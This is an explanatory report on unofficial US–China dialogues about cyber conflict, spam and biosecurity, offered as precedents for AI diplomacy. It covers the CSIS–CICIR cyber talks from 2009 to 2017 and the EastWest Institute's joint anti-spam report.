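# Unofficial US–China dialogues on cybersecurity and biosecurity as precedents for AI

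## What is an unofficial dialogue, and who takes part?

An unofficial dialogue is a meeting at which people from two or more countries discuss a problem between their governments without speaking for those governments. Since 2009, American and Chinese think tanks, science academies and arms-control associations have held many such meetings on cyberattacks, laboratory safety and the misuse of biology. The participants draft recommendations, talk through imaginary crises, get to know each other, and tell officials at home what they heard, but they cannot sign treaties or commit anyone to anything. Americans and Chinese now hold unofficial talks on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) alongside official ones, and the cyber and biological talks are among the closest precedents.

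### The three tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 is official diplomacy, in which ministers, diplomats and other office-holders speak for their governments. Track II (also written Track 2), a term the American diplomat Joseph Montville coined in 1981, is dialogue between people who do not speak for a government, such as scholars, scientists, business people and former officials. Track 1.5 mixes the two, with a non-governmental body hosting the meeting and serving officials taking part in a personal capacity. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, define the tracks in much this way, as does the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026).

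The US–China high-level dialogue on cybercrime was Track 1. China's minister of public security, Guo Shengkun, received an undersecretary of the US Department of Homeland Security in Beijing for its second round in June 2016, the Associated Press reported (Shih 2016). The best-known Track 1.5 dialogue on cybersecurity was between the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. At their May 2011 round, according to CSIS (2011), the American side included people from the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security, and the Chinese side included people from the Foreign Ministry, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and two other ministries. An example of Track II is the talks on the digital economy that the National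 Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR), an American non-profit, began in March 2019. According to NCUSCR, ten Americans and ten Chinese attended the first meeting, some of them experts and some representatives of large technology companies.

The line between Track 1.5 and Track II is harder to draw in practice. Wheeler's *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* bases the distinction on whether officials attend, but officials can steer a meeting without attending, and can attend without fully taking part. James Lewis, who organised the CSIS side of the cyber talks, said that he coordinated the exercises with the State and Defense departments and that officials "start out as observers and become participants", according to Mail & Guardian's *US and China engage in cyber war games* (2012). The charity adviser Founders Pledge, which has paid for several US–China dialogues, interviewed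 organisers and participants for *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* and found that both sides expect everyone present to brief their own government afterwards, even when no official attended. A list of who attended and whom they briefed is therefore a better guide than the label to how close a dialogue is to those in power.

### The usual rules

Nearly every channel has one host institute from each country, and each host picks its own delegation. The venue often alternates. Roberts, in *Taking Stock*, counts 22 meetings of a US–China nuclear dialogue between 2004 and 2019, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. The pairing is uneven, because the Chinese hosts tend to have formal ties to the state. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, notes that one Chinese partner in that nuclear series was affiliated with the PLA and the other, the China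 Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), with the Foreign Ministry. CACDA now also co-hosts biosecurity talks.

The talks are off the record. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, attended the tenth CSIS–CICIR round in January 2017. In CFR's *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017), he gave only his broad impressions and attributed no remark to a named person or organisation. The rule lets participants speak candidly, but it also means that most of the public evidence about these channels comes from hosts' press releases and participants' recollections, and both groups have reason to think the meetings worthwhile.

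Participants speak in a personal capacity, so they can go beyond their government's position and the government can disown what they say. How far they use this freedom varies. Santoro recalls that in the early rounds of the nuclear talks the Chinese side mostly delivered prepared talking points. A real exchange took several years to develop, partly because the two sides used the same words to mean different things. Chinese experts, for instance, avoided the word "deterrence" because it suggested blackmail to them, and the group went back to writing shared glossaries. The biosecurity experts whom NTI and CACDA brought together online in April 2024 also spent part of their session defining key terms. Founders Pledge's interviewees said that Chinese participants often read out statements in the formal sessions and talk more freely over dinner or at the bar.

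### How the talks are supposed to reach a government

R. David Edelman, a former US official, has spent seven years in an unofficial, or Track II, dialogue on AI between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. In *From Geneva*, a Brookings podcast of July 2026, he responded to the criticism that private citizens should not be involved in such matters. He said Track II is a place to explore ideas for overlapping policy, rather than policies themselves, and that governments have "total deniability in the outcomes". They can walk away or take up some of what they hear. His description and the accounts of other practitioners together give a sequence of four steps.

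1. Someone floats an idea. An official who did so might seem to be offering a concession. If a professor does it and the other side recoils, the government can truthfully say that it never made the proposal.
2. The group works on the idea, over days or over years. Edelman's point here is about time: people in government cannot sit through "100-hour dialogues" or write 50-page studies of every question.
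3. The participants carry the result home. USIP lists confidential briefings and memos as the private routes, and speeches, interviews and opinion articles as the public ones. In the digital-economy talks the two teams write a consensus document and the hosts send it to agencies in both governments.
4. Officials adopt the idea, change it or drop it. They owe nobody an explanation, and seldom give credit.

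Chinese and American participants both know that the third step may go through intelligence services. Founders Pledge quotes an American participant in talks on AI and biology who assumed that someone on the Chinese side was assigned to collect information on him. He did not mind, because a report sent that way would reach Beijing faster.

Officials sometimes float ideas in unofficial dialogues before raising them in formal negotiations. Military-to-military talks between the two countries broke off after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, says in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the US side used Track II meetings to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. It then took those ideas into formal negotiations, and Presidents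 Biden and Xi agreed to restart the talks at their 2023 summit. Her account is better evidence than most because it comes from an official who used the channel rather than someone who ran it, but it does not show that the talks would have stayed suspended without the Track II meetings.

The four steps are one theory of how the talks could have an effect. Founders Pledge sets out seven, and several don't require officials to adopt anything: the talks may train experts whom governments later hire, keep communication open when official contact stops, or correct one side's misunderstanding of the other's intentions. Founders Pledge says explicitly that it is describing ways the talks could work, not proving that they do. Santoro doubts that networks of experts are worth much on their own. He points out that the network between American and Russian specialists neither prevented nor limited the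 collapse in relations between their countries. He would judge unofficial talks by whether they lead to official ones.

### What the talks leave behind

The products fall into six kinds.

- Joint statements, to which both hosts put their names. CSIS and CICIR published one after six formal meetings, and Rosenzweig, in *US-China Cyber Dialogue*, drew attention to its separate lists of agreed and unresolved matters.
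- Technical reports. Experts from the EastWest Institute, an American think tank, and the Internet Society of China made joint recommendations on junk email in EastWest Institute's *Fighting Spam to Build Trust* (2011). Perkovich, Levite and colleagues (2021), in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, took on a graver subject, the danger that a cyberattack on nuclear command systems could set off a war.
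- Codes of conduct. The main example is a set of biosecurity guidelines for scientists that Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University developed in 2021 with IAP, the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies.
- Scenario exercises. CSIS and CICIR ran two in 2011. In one, each side described its response to an attack by a sophisticated computer virus; in the other, both knew that the attack had come from the opposite side. Lewis thought the first went well and the second less so. Newspapers called them war games, a term Segal considers inaccurate.
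- Private messages. A week before the 2023 summit half a dozen retired senior American officers met retired Chinese counterparts in Beijing, and The Wire China (2024) reports that Pentagon and White House officials had asked them to sound out the Chinese side.
- Personal contact. Since 2015 the US National Academies have brought American scientists, among them current and former directors of laboratories at the highest containment level (BSL-4), together with the directors of China's own BSL-4 laboratories.

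### The main channels, 2009–2026

The dates in the table below are approximate. CSIS says its talks with CICIR began in 2010, but the two institutes' joint statement counts meetings from 2009. Hosts rarely announce that a dialogue has ended, so the closing year is usually that of the last meeting or publication on record. For the CSIS–CICIR talks, that is the November 2017 round, which Segal (2017) described in *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations*. The National Academies still list their laboratory-safety series as in progress, but this does not prove that it has met recently.

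Some entries are based on a single announcement. Voo, in *Belfer Center Convenes U.S.-China Cyber Security Working Group*, reported a second meeting at Harvard in 2019 and plans for two more that year. Before they turned to the guidelines, the Johns Hopkins and Tianjin centres held a workshop in Washington in July 2019, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security Gathers Experts from China and the United States* (2019). The healthcare channel in Peking University's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Healthcare* is only related to biosecurity, but it is a useful comparison because it met again in July 2025.

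| Years | Hosts | Subject | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009–2017 | CSIS; CICIR | Cyber conflict, rules for states, crisis communication | Rosenzweig; Segal |
| 2010–2011 | EastWest Institute; Internet Society of China | Spam | EastWest Institute |
| 2011–2012 | Two academies each from the US, Britain and China | Synthetic biology | National Academies |
| 2015– | US National Academies; Chinese Academy of Sciences; China's disease-control centre | Emerging infections, laboratory safety | National Academies |
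| 2017–2025 | National Committee; Peking University | Healthcare | Peking University |
| c. 2018–2021 | Carnegie Endowment; Shanghai Institutes for International Studies | Cyber threats to nuclear command | Perkovich and colleagues |
| 2019 | Harvard's Belfer Center; China Institute for International Strategic Studies | Risks of cyber conflict | Voo |
| 2019–2021 | Johns Hopkins; Tianjin University | Synthetic biology, conduct of scientists | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security; IAP |
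| 2019–2023 | National Committee; a succession of Chinese partners | Digital economy, including data and chips | NCUSCR |
| 2024– | NTI; CACDA | Biosecurity, including AI in biology | NTI; NTI |

### Why people concerned with AI look here

The cybersecurity and biosecurity dialogues are precedents for AI partly because the subjects have begun to merge. Edelman says Washington and Beijing both fear that terrorists or criminals will use AI to make biological weapons or to hack. In March 2024, before the two governments' first official AI talks, The Diplomat's *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue Should Start With an Eye on Chem-Bio* (2024) urged them to begin with systems that could help terrorist groups build biological and chemical weapons. By February 2026, NTI (2026) and CACDA had put AI into the title of a joint biosecurity statement. The older fields also resemble AI in practical ways. Companies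 and universities hold much of the knowledge, the same tools can be used for good or harm, and Americans and Chinese kept meeting through years of deep mistrust. Anyone planning AI talks faces the same conditions and can look at how the earlier talks fared.

### Three tests

For every channel in the table, we can ask what it produced, whether it survived, and whether anyone can show that it influenced a government.

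Written output is the easiest result to check, since hosts like to publish. A text is useful if an official or a laboratory director could act on it. Signatories give up very little by endorsing a general call for more cooperation.

A dialogue that keeps meeting after a crisis has survived it only if people of similar standing return and still discuss the hard subjects. The nuclear dialogue that Santoro studied kept meeting after 2017, but from 2018 the seniority and quality of the Chinese participants dropped sharply, and the dialogue then lost much of its funding.

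Santoro thinks the question of whether the nuclear talks changed official thinking is "most certainly unanswerable". That may be too strong for every case, but some kinds of evidence are much stronger than others. Participants often claim credit. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told NPR that only years of quiet Track II work had made possible the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. He may be right, though governments can also reach the same sensible conclusion as their experts independently. Testimony from an official who used a channel, such as Beran's, is stronger evidence. A government's own public act on a named unofficial text is stronger still. In United Nations' *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2021), China's ambassador sent the Tianjin guidelines to the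 Secretary-General on his government's instructions. The letter proves that Beijing used the text in its diplomacy, but doesn't show whether any laboratory changed how it works.

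## What happened in the CSIS–CICIR cyber talks?

The dialogue between CSIS and CICIR opened in Washington in December 2009 and ran to at least eleven sessions over the next eight years. Several American participants wrote about the sessions, so we can trace what each side argued and how much of it changed.

### The sessions

China proposed the talks. In *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Harold, Libicki and Cevallos (2016) write that Beijing wanted to counter growing American complaints about cyber espionage. They draw on their own participation in the first nine sessions. If they are right about the motive, China stood to gain from holding the talks, whatever the outcome. CICIR staffed the Chinese side, and CSIS led an American team from several Washington think tanks.

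The hosts give two launch dates, 2009 and 2010, and the earlier is almost certainly right. Harold and colleagues give a month and city for the 2009 launch. CSIS also numbered the May 2011 meeting as the fourth, and the hosts met roughly twice a year, in Beijing in spring or summer and in Washington in early winter, so counting back puts the first meeting in 2009. Segal is the best source for the later sessions. *U.S. and China in Cyberspace* describes the June 2012 session, which he had attended a week earlier, and he also wrote up both 2017 sessions.

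The table lists the sessions with a known date. The session numbers for December 2011, June 2012 and November 2017 were worked out by counting forward from sessions that the hosts or participants numbered.

| Session | Date and place | Main event or subject | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | December 2009, Washington | Opening session | Harold and colleagues |
| 4 | May 2011, Beijing | First scenario exercise | CSIS; Mail & Guardian |
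| 5 | December 2011, Washington | Second scenario exercise | Mail & Guardian |
| 6 | June 2012, Beijing | Discussion that led to the joint statement | Segal |
| 8 | May 2013 | Last session before a 21-month gap | Harold and colleagues |
| 9 | February 2015, Washington | Return after the gap | Harold and colleagues |
| 10 | January 2017, Beijing | Russian hacking in the US election | CFR |
| 11 | November 2017 | UN rules, military operations | Segal |

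The talks became much less frequent, with eight sessions in the first three and a half years and three in the next four and a half.

### How the officials came in

The dialogue began as Track II, but both delegations gradually added more officials, and Harold and colleagues argue that "Track 1.5" came to describe it better. By May 2011 the Chinese side included people from the Foreign Ministry, the PLA, the Ministry of Public Security (which runs the police) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (which regulates telecoms).

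*U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge*, Segal's 2022 testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, adds the FBI to the American participants and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, to the Chinese ones. Sulmeyer and Chang write in *Three Observations on China's Approach to State Action in Cyberspace* (2017) that at the tenth session they also met people from the Ministry of Defense and the national computer emergency response team, along with a handful of independent researchers. Most of the offices that would have a say in a cyber agreement therefore had someone at one or more of the sessions.

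It is less clear whether they were the right people. Lewis (2017), who organised the CSIS side, pointed to a disconnect between the positions China's Foreign Ministry takes in negotiations and what its military does, in his testimony *China's Information Controls, Global Media Influence, and Cyber Warfare Strategy*. According to Segal, the PLA sent people from its foreign affairs office to the governments' official talks, but nobody from cyber operations. If it did the same for the unofficial sessions, the Americans were putting their questions about military hacking to people who may not have known the answers.

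### The scenario exercises of 2011

The two exercises were an attempt to get past general statements. The first, in Beijing, concerned a virus of the same kind as Stuxnet, a program that had disabled centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The second, in Washington that December, made the other side the known attacker. (Mail & Guardian places the Beijing exercise in June 2011. CSIS has the meeting on 30 and 31 May, and the two are presumably the same event.)

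A small change made the second scenario much harder than the first. In the first, nobody knew who had sent the virus, so the Americans and Chinese could talk as fellow victims. In the second, each side knew that the other had done it, so they had to discuss retaliation, and the Chinese side could no longer give its usual answer that nobody can tell where an attack comes from.

James Lewis called the two exercises "quite amazing" but did not tell the newspaper why the second had gone "not so well". In the same interview, he described the PLA as very hostile and said he thought the Chinese officials who favoured cooperation were weaker than those who favoured conflict. But he also said that China sent knowledgeable people, and he wanted the exercises to continue because the two countries' forces operated close together and could easily misjudge each other.

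Segal, writing for CFR, objects to the name "war games" because the two sides used the scenarios to discuss how they might respond to certain attacks and what cooperation and communication they would expect from other states. That is closer to a seminar on a hypothetical case than to a game in which opposing teams make moves against each other. Segal blames inaccurate reporting, but the reporters had some excuse, since Mail & Guardian quotes Lewis using the phrase twice.

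### The joint statement of 2012

The introduction to the joint statement, which Rosenzweig quotes, lists modest goals: to reduce misperceptions, to make each country's authorities and approach clearer to the other, and to look for areas of cooperation, including confidence-building measures and rules.

The participants agreed that limiting the use of cyber weapons and cooperating more closely to secure networks were in both countries' interest, according to *U.S., China Talks Address Cyber-Weapons, Not Cyber-Spying* (Lemos, 2012), which drew partly on an interview with Segal. The participants also discussed better communication in a crisis and the danger of attacks by third parties.

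Putting this into practice was much harder. Each side feared that the other would hide back doors in the equipment or software it sold, and neither had an easy remedy. They also lacked a reliable channel for communicating in a crisis. Segal thought China faced serious domestic obstacles to setting one up and to letting its police cooperate with foreign forces. The two sides reached no agreement on limiting cyber espionage, although China had proposed the talks because of American complaints about it.

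The introduction also claims that the institutes' agreements "have directly promoted cybersecurity cooperation between the two countries". Segal's account of the June session gives little support for this. He wrote that both sides believed their governments strongly wanted to cooperate, but had little idea what they could do to build trust. When the Americans pressed for examples, Chinese analysts named protecting critical infrastructure and fighting crime, then added that the conditions might not be right. They answered calls for more openness by saying that openness is difficult for the weaker side.

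The session was more useful for revealing practical gaps. Participants disagreed on how many hotlines existed between the two countries. There were at least two, and the Americans considered them basically useless. At least one Chinese analyst seemed to treat everything in American newspapers as true and as the US government's official view. He or a colleague cited a report that Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, had admitted to hacking al-Qaeda websites in Yemen. It later turned out that the State Department had bought advertisements instead.

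The Chinese participants complained that Washington had not engaged with a proposed code of conduct for information security that China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan had sent to the UN. Segal paraphrases the complaint as "Isn't there anything in the International Code that you like?" The Americans objected to the substance of the code because it would have treated some political speech as a security threat, but the Chinese participants seemed to resent the lack of engagement as much as the disagreement. The Americans had perhaps not taken this grievance seriously enough.

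### The break after May 2013

The institutes held their eighth session in May 2013 and did not meet again until February 2015. Harold and colleagues attributed the gap to "the beginning and termination" of official talks. The two governments opened a cyber working group in 2013, and China left it in May 2014 after the United States indicted five PLA officers for hacking American companies.

This explanation combines two different causes. While the official group was meeting, there was less need for an unofficial substitute. After the group collapsed, a substitute would have been most useful, yet the institutes didn't meet for another nine months. Harold and colleagues don't say how much of the delay came from the quarrel and how much from the time it takes to organise a meeting.

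The unofficial talks resumed somewhat earlier than the formal ones, though they did not keep communication going through the crisis. The formal talks were still suspended in May 2015, three months after the ninth session, when the three RAND researchers interviewed officials and scholars in Beijing. The interviewees insisted that formal negotiation was impossible while the officers were under indictment, but they were open to less formal discussion.

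### What changed over nine sessions

Harold and colleagues judged that the nine sessions "were marked more by continuity than change". Participants from both countries were mostly still voicing the positions they had brought six years earlier.

On sovereignty, the Chinese side held throughout the talks that each state should control information within its borders. It also complained that the United States dominated the internet and so had less to worry about than anyone else. As examples, Chinese participants said that their country's credit card and airline reservation systems were located in the United States, that a Microsoft upgrade had turned many Chinese screens dark in 2008, and that Microsoft had persuaded an American court to shut down a Chinese website in 2012. They concluded that American complaints about cyberattacks were groundless.

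The two sides were also deadlocked on attribution. The Chinese side did not trust American claims about who had carried out an attack, largely because China was not good at tracing attacks itself. It therefore also rejected the American claim to a right to respond. Lewis testified that Chinese contacts also feared that an explicit reference to self-defence in any agreement might legitimise American cyber operations against China.

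The Chinese participants understood the Americans' concerns about commercial espionage but would not discuss whether the practice was legitimate. Washington wanted them to accept that spying on governments is normal but stealing from companies is not. They responded by appealing to mutual trust, and argued that the United States should show trust by not accusing China of cybercrime. CSIS's *Moving Forward with the Obama-Xi Cybersecurity Agreement*, a commentary on the two presidents' September 2015 deal, likewise describes espionage as a subject China had refused to discuss until then.

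Some Chinese fears faded over the course of the talks. Early on, Chinese participants suspected that Cyber Storm, a series of exercises run by the US Department of Homeland Security, was preparation for an American cyberwar, but they later dropped the idea. They also grew less afraid that the internet would overwhelm Chinese society, so they rarely countered American complaints about hacking with complaints about American support for dissidents online. Their worry that Washington controlled the internet's address system lasted beyond the first nine sessions but had eased by January 2017, after the US government gave up its contract with the body that manages those addresses, a step Chinese participants praised.

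It is hard to credit the dialogue with much of this. The handover of the address system was a change in American policy. Lewis attributes the calmer Chinese attitude to the internet to Beijing's growing confidence that it could control its own networks. The misunderstanding the meetings most likely cleared up was over Cyber Storm, since the Americans there could explain what the exercises were for. But Harold and colleagues record only that the suspicion went away, without saying why.

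The three researchers also offer a reason why the main positions changed so little. In what they call the American model, rules are neutral boundaries that serve everybody, and a state has to respond when someone crosses one. In the Chinese model, rules reflect the balance of power, and a breach matters only for what it reveals about the wider relationship. Someone who holds the first view will find the second cynical, and will seem hypocritical to those who hold the second. The two governments also gave the subject different priority. One Chinese interviewee guessed that cybersecurity was among Washington's top five concerns with China and might not be in Beijing's top ten. The researchers suspected that China wanted to get away from the dispute more than to settle it.

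### The two sessions of 2017

Russia's hacking of the Democratic National Committee during the 2016 US election was not on the agenda for the tenth session, in January 2017, but participants raised it repeatedly. Segal wrote one account of the session, and Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, and Chang, a former congressional staff member, wrote a separate one. The two accounts agree on the main points, which makes both more credible.

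The Chinese participants did not accept that the Americans had proved Russia's responsibility. They criticised the US sanctions as unilateral, though one of them also thought the response far too weak for something Washington called a threat to democracy. Some were pleased to see the United States treated as they believed it had treated others, and thought the flood of false news during the campaign showed why China regulates the internet.

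Sulmeyer and Chang were "continually surprised" at how often their Chinese counterparts said that attributing cyberattacks is nearly impossible. The counterparts added that only the United States could do it and asked it to share the technology. Sulmeyer and Chang wrote that it was as if the ability lay in some magic device. Segal suspected that this position was partly tactical, because Beijing benefits when people doubt American claims about who hacked whom. He found that the session "covered little new ground" on US–China relations in general.

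Even so, the Chinese position was somewhat flexible. When the Americans pushed, Chinese participants implicitly acknowledged that a state might respond to an attack on its own and by means other than diplomacy, and that China might too, depending on its capabilities. Segal also noticed some interest in having a neutral third party investigate attacks. Harold, Libicki and Cevallos had discussed this idea after their interviews in Beijing. In those interviews, they had suggested that both countries promise not to attack each other's critical infrastructure. The Chinese interviewees liked the promise, but they believed that America could catch China cheating and that China could not catch America. An investigator whom both sides trusted might have removed that obstacle. The interest in a third party is the clearest case in the series of participants working on a new idea instead of defending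 an old one, but Segal's report on the November session does not mention the idea.

In November the main subject was the United Nations, where a group of government experts had agreed on reports about rules for cyberspace in 2013 and 2015 but failed to agree on a third in June 2017. The Chinese speakers were keen to keep the UN discussion going and offered several ways to do it, including a new forum open to more countries. Segal thought an open forum would be unworkable. Russia later proposed one, and the General Assembly approved it. Segal told the congressional commission in 2022 that this forum had reaffirmed the rules agreed in 2015. It is unclear whether the Chinese speakers knew in November that the proposal was coming, but a good memo on the session would have left an American official less surprised by it.

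The Chinese side refused to discuss military cyber operations. Some Chinese defence analysts had written about how a cyber conflict might escalate, and the Americans asked how far those articles reflected official thinking. The Chinese replied that researchers should keep to official documents, which offered no guidance on the matter. Segal attributed the refusal to lasting anger over the 2014 indictment. The Americans also gave what he took to be a mild warning about "backsliding" on the 2015 espionage agreement, to which he heard no reply.

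### Did the series end?

Neither institute seems to have announced an end to the talks, but they had probably lapsed by 2021. In February 2022 testimony, Segal described the series in the past tense, as "at least nine" dialogues. That count is too low, since he had attended the tenth and eleventh himself, but it does not suggest there were many more.

CICIR's dealings with Europe point the same way. It went on holding a similar cyber dialogue with a Dutch partner, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, known as HCSS, and 42 people came to the eighth meeting in Beijing in September 2019. When the ninth took place in October 2021, HCSS called it the longest-running Track II format on cyber policy in the world. The American series had met at least eleven times, so the boast makes most sense if it was no longer running. (HCSS may also have left it out as Track 1.5, though it had used that label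 for its own dialogue two years earlier.)

There is little evidence that the dialogue continued. An undated National Interest biography, *James A. Lewis*, describes him in the present tense as leading a long-running dialogue with CICIR, but such biographies often go years without an update. CSIS had not given up on unofficial talks with China, since according to its *U.S.-China Scholarly Exchange*, it began two other Track II dialogues with Chinese counterparts early in the pandemic, one of them on science and technology. But Lewis had become pessimistic about cybersecurity negotiations. *Shaping the ground for bilateral cybersecurity negotiations* (Lewis, 2021) concluded that meaningful negotiation was not possible in the near term, because China would compromise only on its own terms and the United States would not take a Chinese concession at face value.

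### Was it worth hearing the same positions again?

In August 2012, after six sessions, Segal told Lemos that "we understand each other's differences". If that was true, the purpose of the next five sessions is open to question.

Lewis had hoped for more than understanding, telling the newspaper in 2012 that the Americans wanted to find ways to change China's behaviour. By that standard, the dialogue achieved little. Lewis describes one important shift in China's position, which came at the UN in June 2013, weeks after the eighth session, when China dropped its opposition and accepted that international law applies in cyberspace. Although Lewis had good reason to credit his own dialogue, he thinks China changed its position because Chinese officials did not want Xi, who was about to meet Obama, to have to explain why China was the only country holding out.

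The case for the talks is stronger when they are judged by the joint statement's goal of reducing misperceptions, which is a fairer standard. Much of what the Americans learned after 2012 was about Chinese reactions to new events. They heard how Chinese officials and scholars saw the Russian hacking, what they wanted after the breakdown at the UN, and how much they still resented the indictment three years later. Some of this, such as the half-admission about unilateral responses, would not have appeared in an official statement. The Chinese side also used the meetings to learn. In January 2017 its members asked Segal several times whether the Trump administration would continue the official cyber talks. The exchanges took a small delegation 36 hours in Beijing.

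These accounts all come from Americans. They describe in detail how Chinese participants repeated themselves but include much less about how Americans did the same, although Harold and colleagues say plainly that neither side changed its position. A Chinese participant might well say that the Americans raised commercial espionage at every session and never answered the question about the code of conduct.

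Sulmeyer and Chang defended the dialogue on other grounds, arguing that it kept a channel open regardless of political conditions. The gap in the talks from 2013 to 2015 and their apparent lapse after 2017 weaken this claim. Segal told the commission in 2022 that American diplomacy would continue to have little impact on Chinese behaviour in cyberspace. He still recommended a direct dialogue with Beijing on cyber doctrine and operations, a subject the Chinese delegation had refused to discuss in November 2017.

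## What did narrower joint projects on cyber risk produce?

While CSIS and CICIR debated rules for states, other Americans and Chinese tried to write together about narrower subjects. The best-documented attempt paired the EastWest Institute with the Internet Society of China, an association whose members include the country's largest internet providers. ITU's *China*, a country profile from the UN's telecommunications agency, calls the society "quasi-governmental". The institute began convening Americans and Chinese in 2009, and in 2011 the two organisations published *Fighting Spam to Build Trust*, a report on junk email.

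### Why the two sides chose spam

Karl Rauscher, an engineer who had spent most of his career at Bell Labs, led the American team. His Chinese counterpart, Zhou Yonglin, headed the society's network security committee and also ran operations at China's national computer emergency response team, which tied him to the state.

In Dark Reading's *U.S., China Team To Fight Spam*, Rauscher said the two countries obviously distrusted each other, so they had to start with a goal they clearly shared. He called spam a "stepping stone" to larger subjects. Spam made up about 90 per cent of email at the time and often carried viruses or fraud, and network operators in both countries paid to move and filter it.

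EastWest Institute's *First China-U.S. Effort to Fight Spam* gives China's recent success against spam as another reason. The team compared five industry rankings of the countries that sent the most spam. The United States came first in three of them, while only one listed China, in tenth place. The Chinese side therefore had the better record on spam, though Americans did most of the complaining in talks about hacking.

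The institute exaggerated somewhat when it presented the project as the first time that experts from the two countries had worked together on a major problem in cyberspace. The Internet Society of China had already signed a memorandum on spam with AOL, eBay, Microsoft and Yahoo in 2004. Meeting notes from that year, kept by the Mutual Internet Practices Association, record that it was very hard to get Chinese providers to act on a complaint. Chinese providers had trouble getting off American blacklists, which list internet addresses from which other networks refuse mail. There were 250 to 500 of these lists, each with its own removal procedure. The 2011 report still described poor contact between engineers and unfair blacklisting, so the earlier memorandum had evidently not solved either problem.

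### How the team worked

Counting the two leaders, 20 Chinese and 14 Americans took part. Many worked for companies that carried or filtered email, such as Tencent, Netease and China Telecom in China and Google, AT&T and Comcast in the United States. The EastWest Institute counts 50 meetings, some online and others in cities such as Beijing, Brussels and Dallas. Both leaders briefed officials in their capitals as the work progressed.

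The team listed more than a hundred possible changes to reduce spam. The Chinese scored each idea from 0 to 9 for how good it was in theory and in practice, while the Americans scored it from 1 to 10 for desirability and effectiveness. An idea went forward only if it scored above the midpoint on all four scales. Either side could therefore block an idea without openly arguing against it, but the method also favoured uncontroversial ideas.

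Some of the Americans were surprised that the Chinese preferred to have industry take the lead rather than the government. The Chinese were more critical of the 2003 US anti-spam law than the Americans were.

Politics still affected the work on spam. The Chinese experts counted material that might cause "social instability" among the harms of spam. The team defined spam without reference to content, as uninvited, high-volume, widely distributed electronic messages. But it also said it aimed to reduce messages that were illegal in either the sending or the receiving country. By that standard, a banned political newsletter sent in bulk to readers in China would be a legitimate target. A footnote calls messages with a humanitarian purpose "a difficult special case" without discussing them further. Another EastWest paper, *Cyber Detente Between the United States and China* (Austin and Gady, 2012),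 points out that China also used spam filters to censor internet traffic.

### What the report asked operators to do

The team first recommended a standing forum in which network operators and email providers from the US, China and other countries would cooperate against spam. It thought existing industry groups could provide this forum if they changed their charters, admitted members from the other country and met in places those members could reach. The team also recommended that operators voluntarily adopt 46 practices. The following three are examples.

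**Blocking port 25.** Mail servers pass messages to each other through a numbered channel called port 25. Home computers rarely need it because they hand outgoing mail to the internet provider's server, which sends it on. Criminals who hijack a home computer often use it to send spam through port 25 straight to the recipients' servers. If the provider blocks port 25 for home customers by default, this spam never leaves its network. Customers who need to run a mail server can ask for an exception.

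In a feedback loop, when someone marks a message as spam, the recipient's email provider reports it to the network it came from. Engineers there can then find the account or infected computer and shut it off. These reports matter more across borders, because an American provider that cannot reach anyone in China will probably just block the address, and the Chinese provider may not find out why its customers' mail has stopped arriving.

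DomainKeys Identified Mail, or DKIM, lets a network add a cryptographic signature to each message it sends and publish a key with which anyone can check it. A valid signature shows that the message came from a network authorised to use the domain name in the signature and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way. Spammers can sign their mail too, but a network that signs everything builds a reputation under its own name.

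These are sensible measures, but the list is weaker on spammers' motives, which the team considered the most important target because preventing spam is cheaper than dealing with it later. The first practice is only for companies and policymakers to "consider" measures that would make spamming less attractive. The third is to educate potential spammers, and the suggested methods include posters and flyers.

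None of the 46 practices deals with banks, which a separate study published at about the same time identified as a more precise target. According to iTnews' *Call for banks to blacklist spammers*, researchers bought about 100 products advertised by spam and found that three banks handled the payments for 95 per cent of the medicines, replica goods and software on offer. If American card issuers refused to settle with those banks, much of the trade would lose its income.

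### Did operators adopt the practices?

Rauscher told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in July 2013 that both recommendations were in force and that an international industry group, the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), had made them permanent. He added that companies and governments were implementing more than half of the 27 recommendations the institute had made across all its cyber work. He was describing his own project to legislators, and in his spoken testimony he did not name any operator that had changed its practices.

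His claim is hard to check because the team accepted only practices that somebody was already using successfully. A provider that blocks port 25 may never have heard of the report. To show that the report influenced operators, we would need to know what they did before and after 2011, and to hear from some of them why they changed.

A fall in spam would not prove that the joint project worked either, although the report lists it as a measure of success. Spam from China to the United States had already fallen for three years in a row. The Internet Society of China says it set up its anti-spam platform in 2007 and its complaint centre in 2008, before the joint project began.

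There is better evidence that the project put people in touch. Michael O'Reirdan, then chairman of the industry group, told Dark Reading that the institute could reach Chinese providers who had until then been "difficult to access". He had no obvious reason to flatter the institute, though one of his Comcast colleagues was on the project team. He spoke before the report came out, so he could vouch only for the introductions.

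### From spam to hacking

Austin and Gady, at the institute, argued in 2012 that all diplomacy, including unofficial talks, needed to be more intense, address more concrete problems, and involve many more people, especially soldiers and business people. They cited a Brookings study from earlier that year that concluded the unofficial talks were far too small for the job. The spam team had many company engineers, but its published list includes no serving soldiers.

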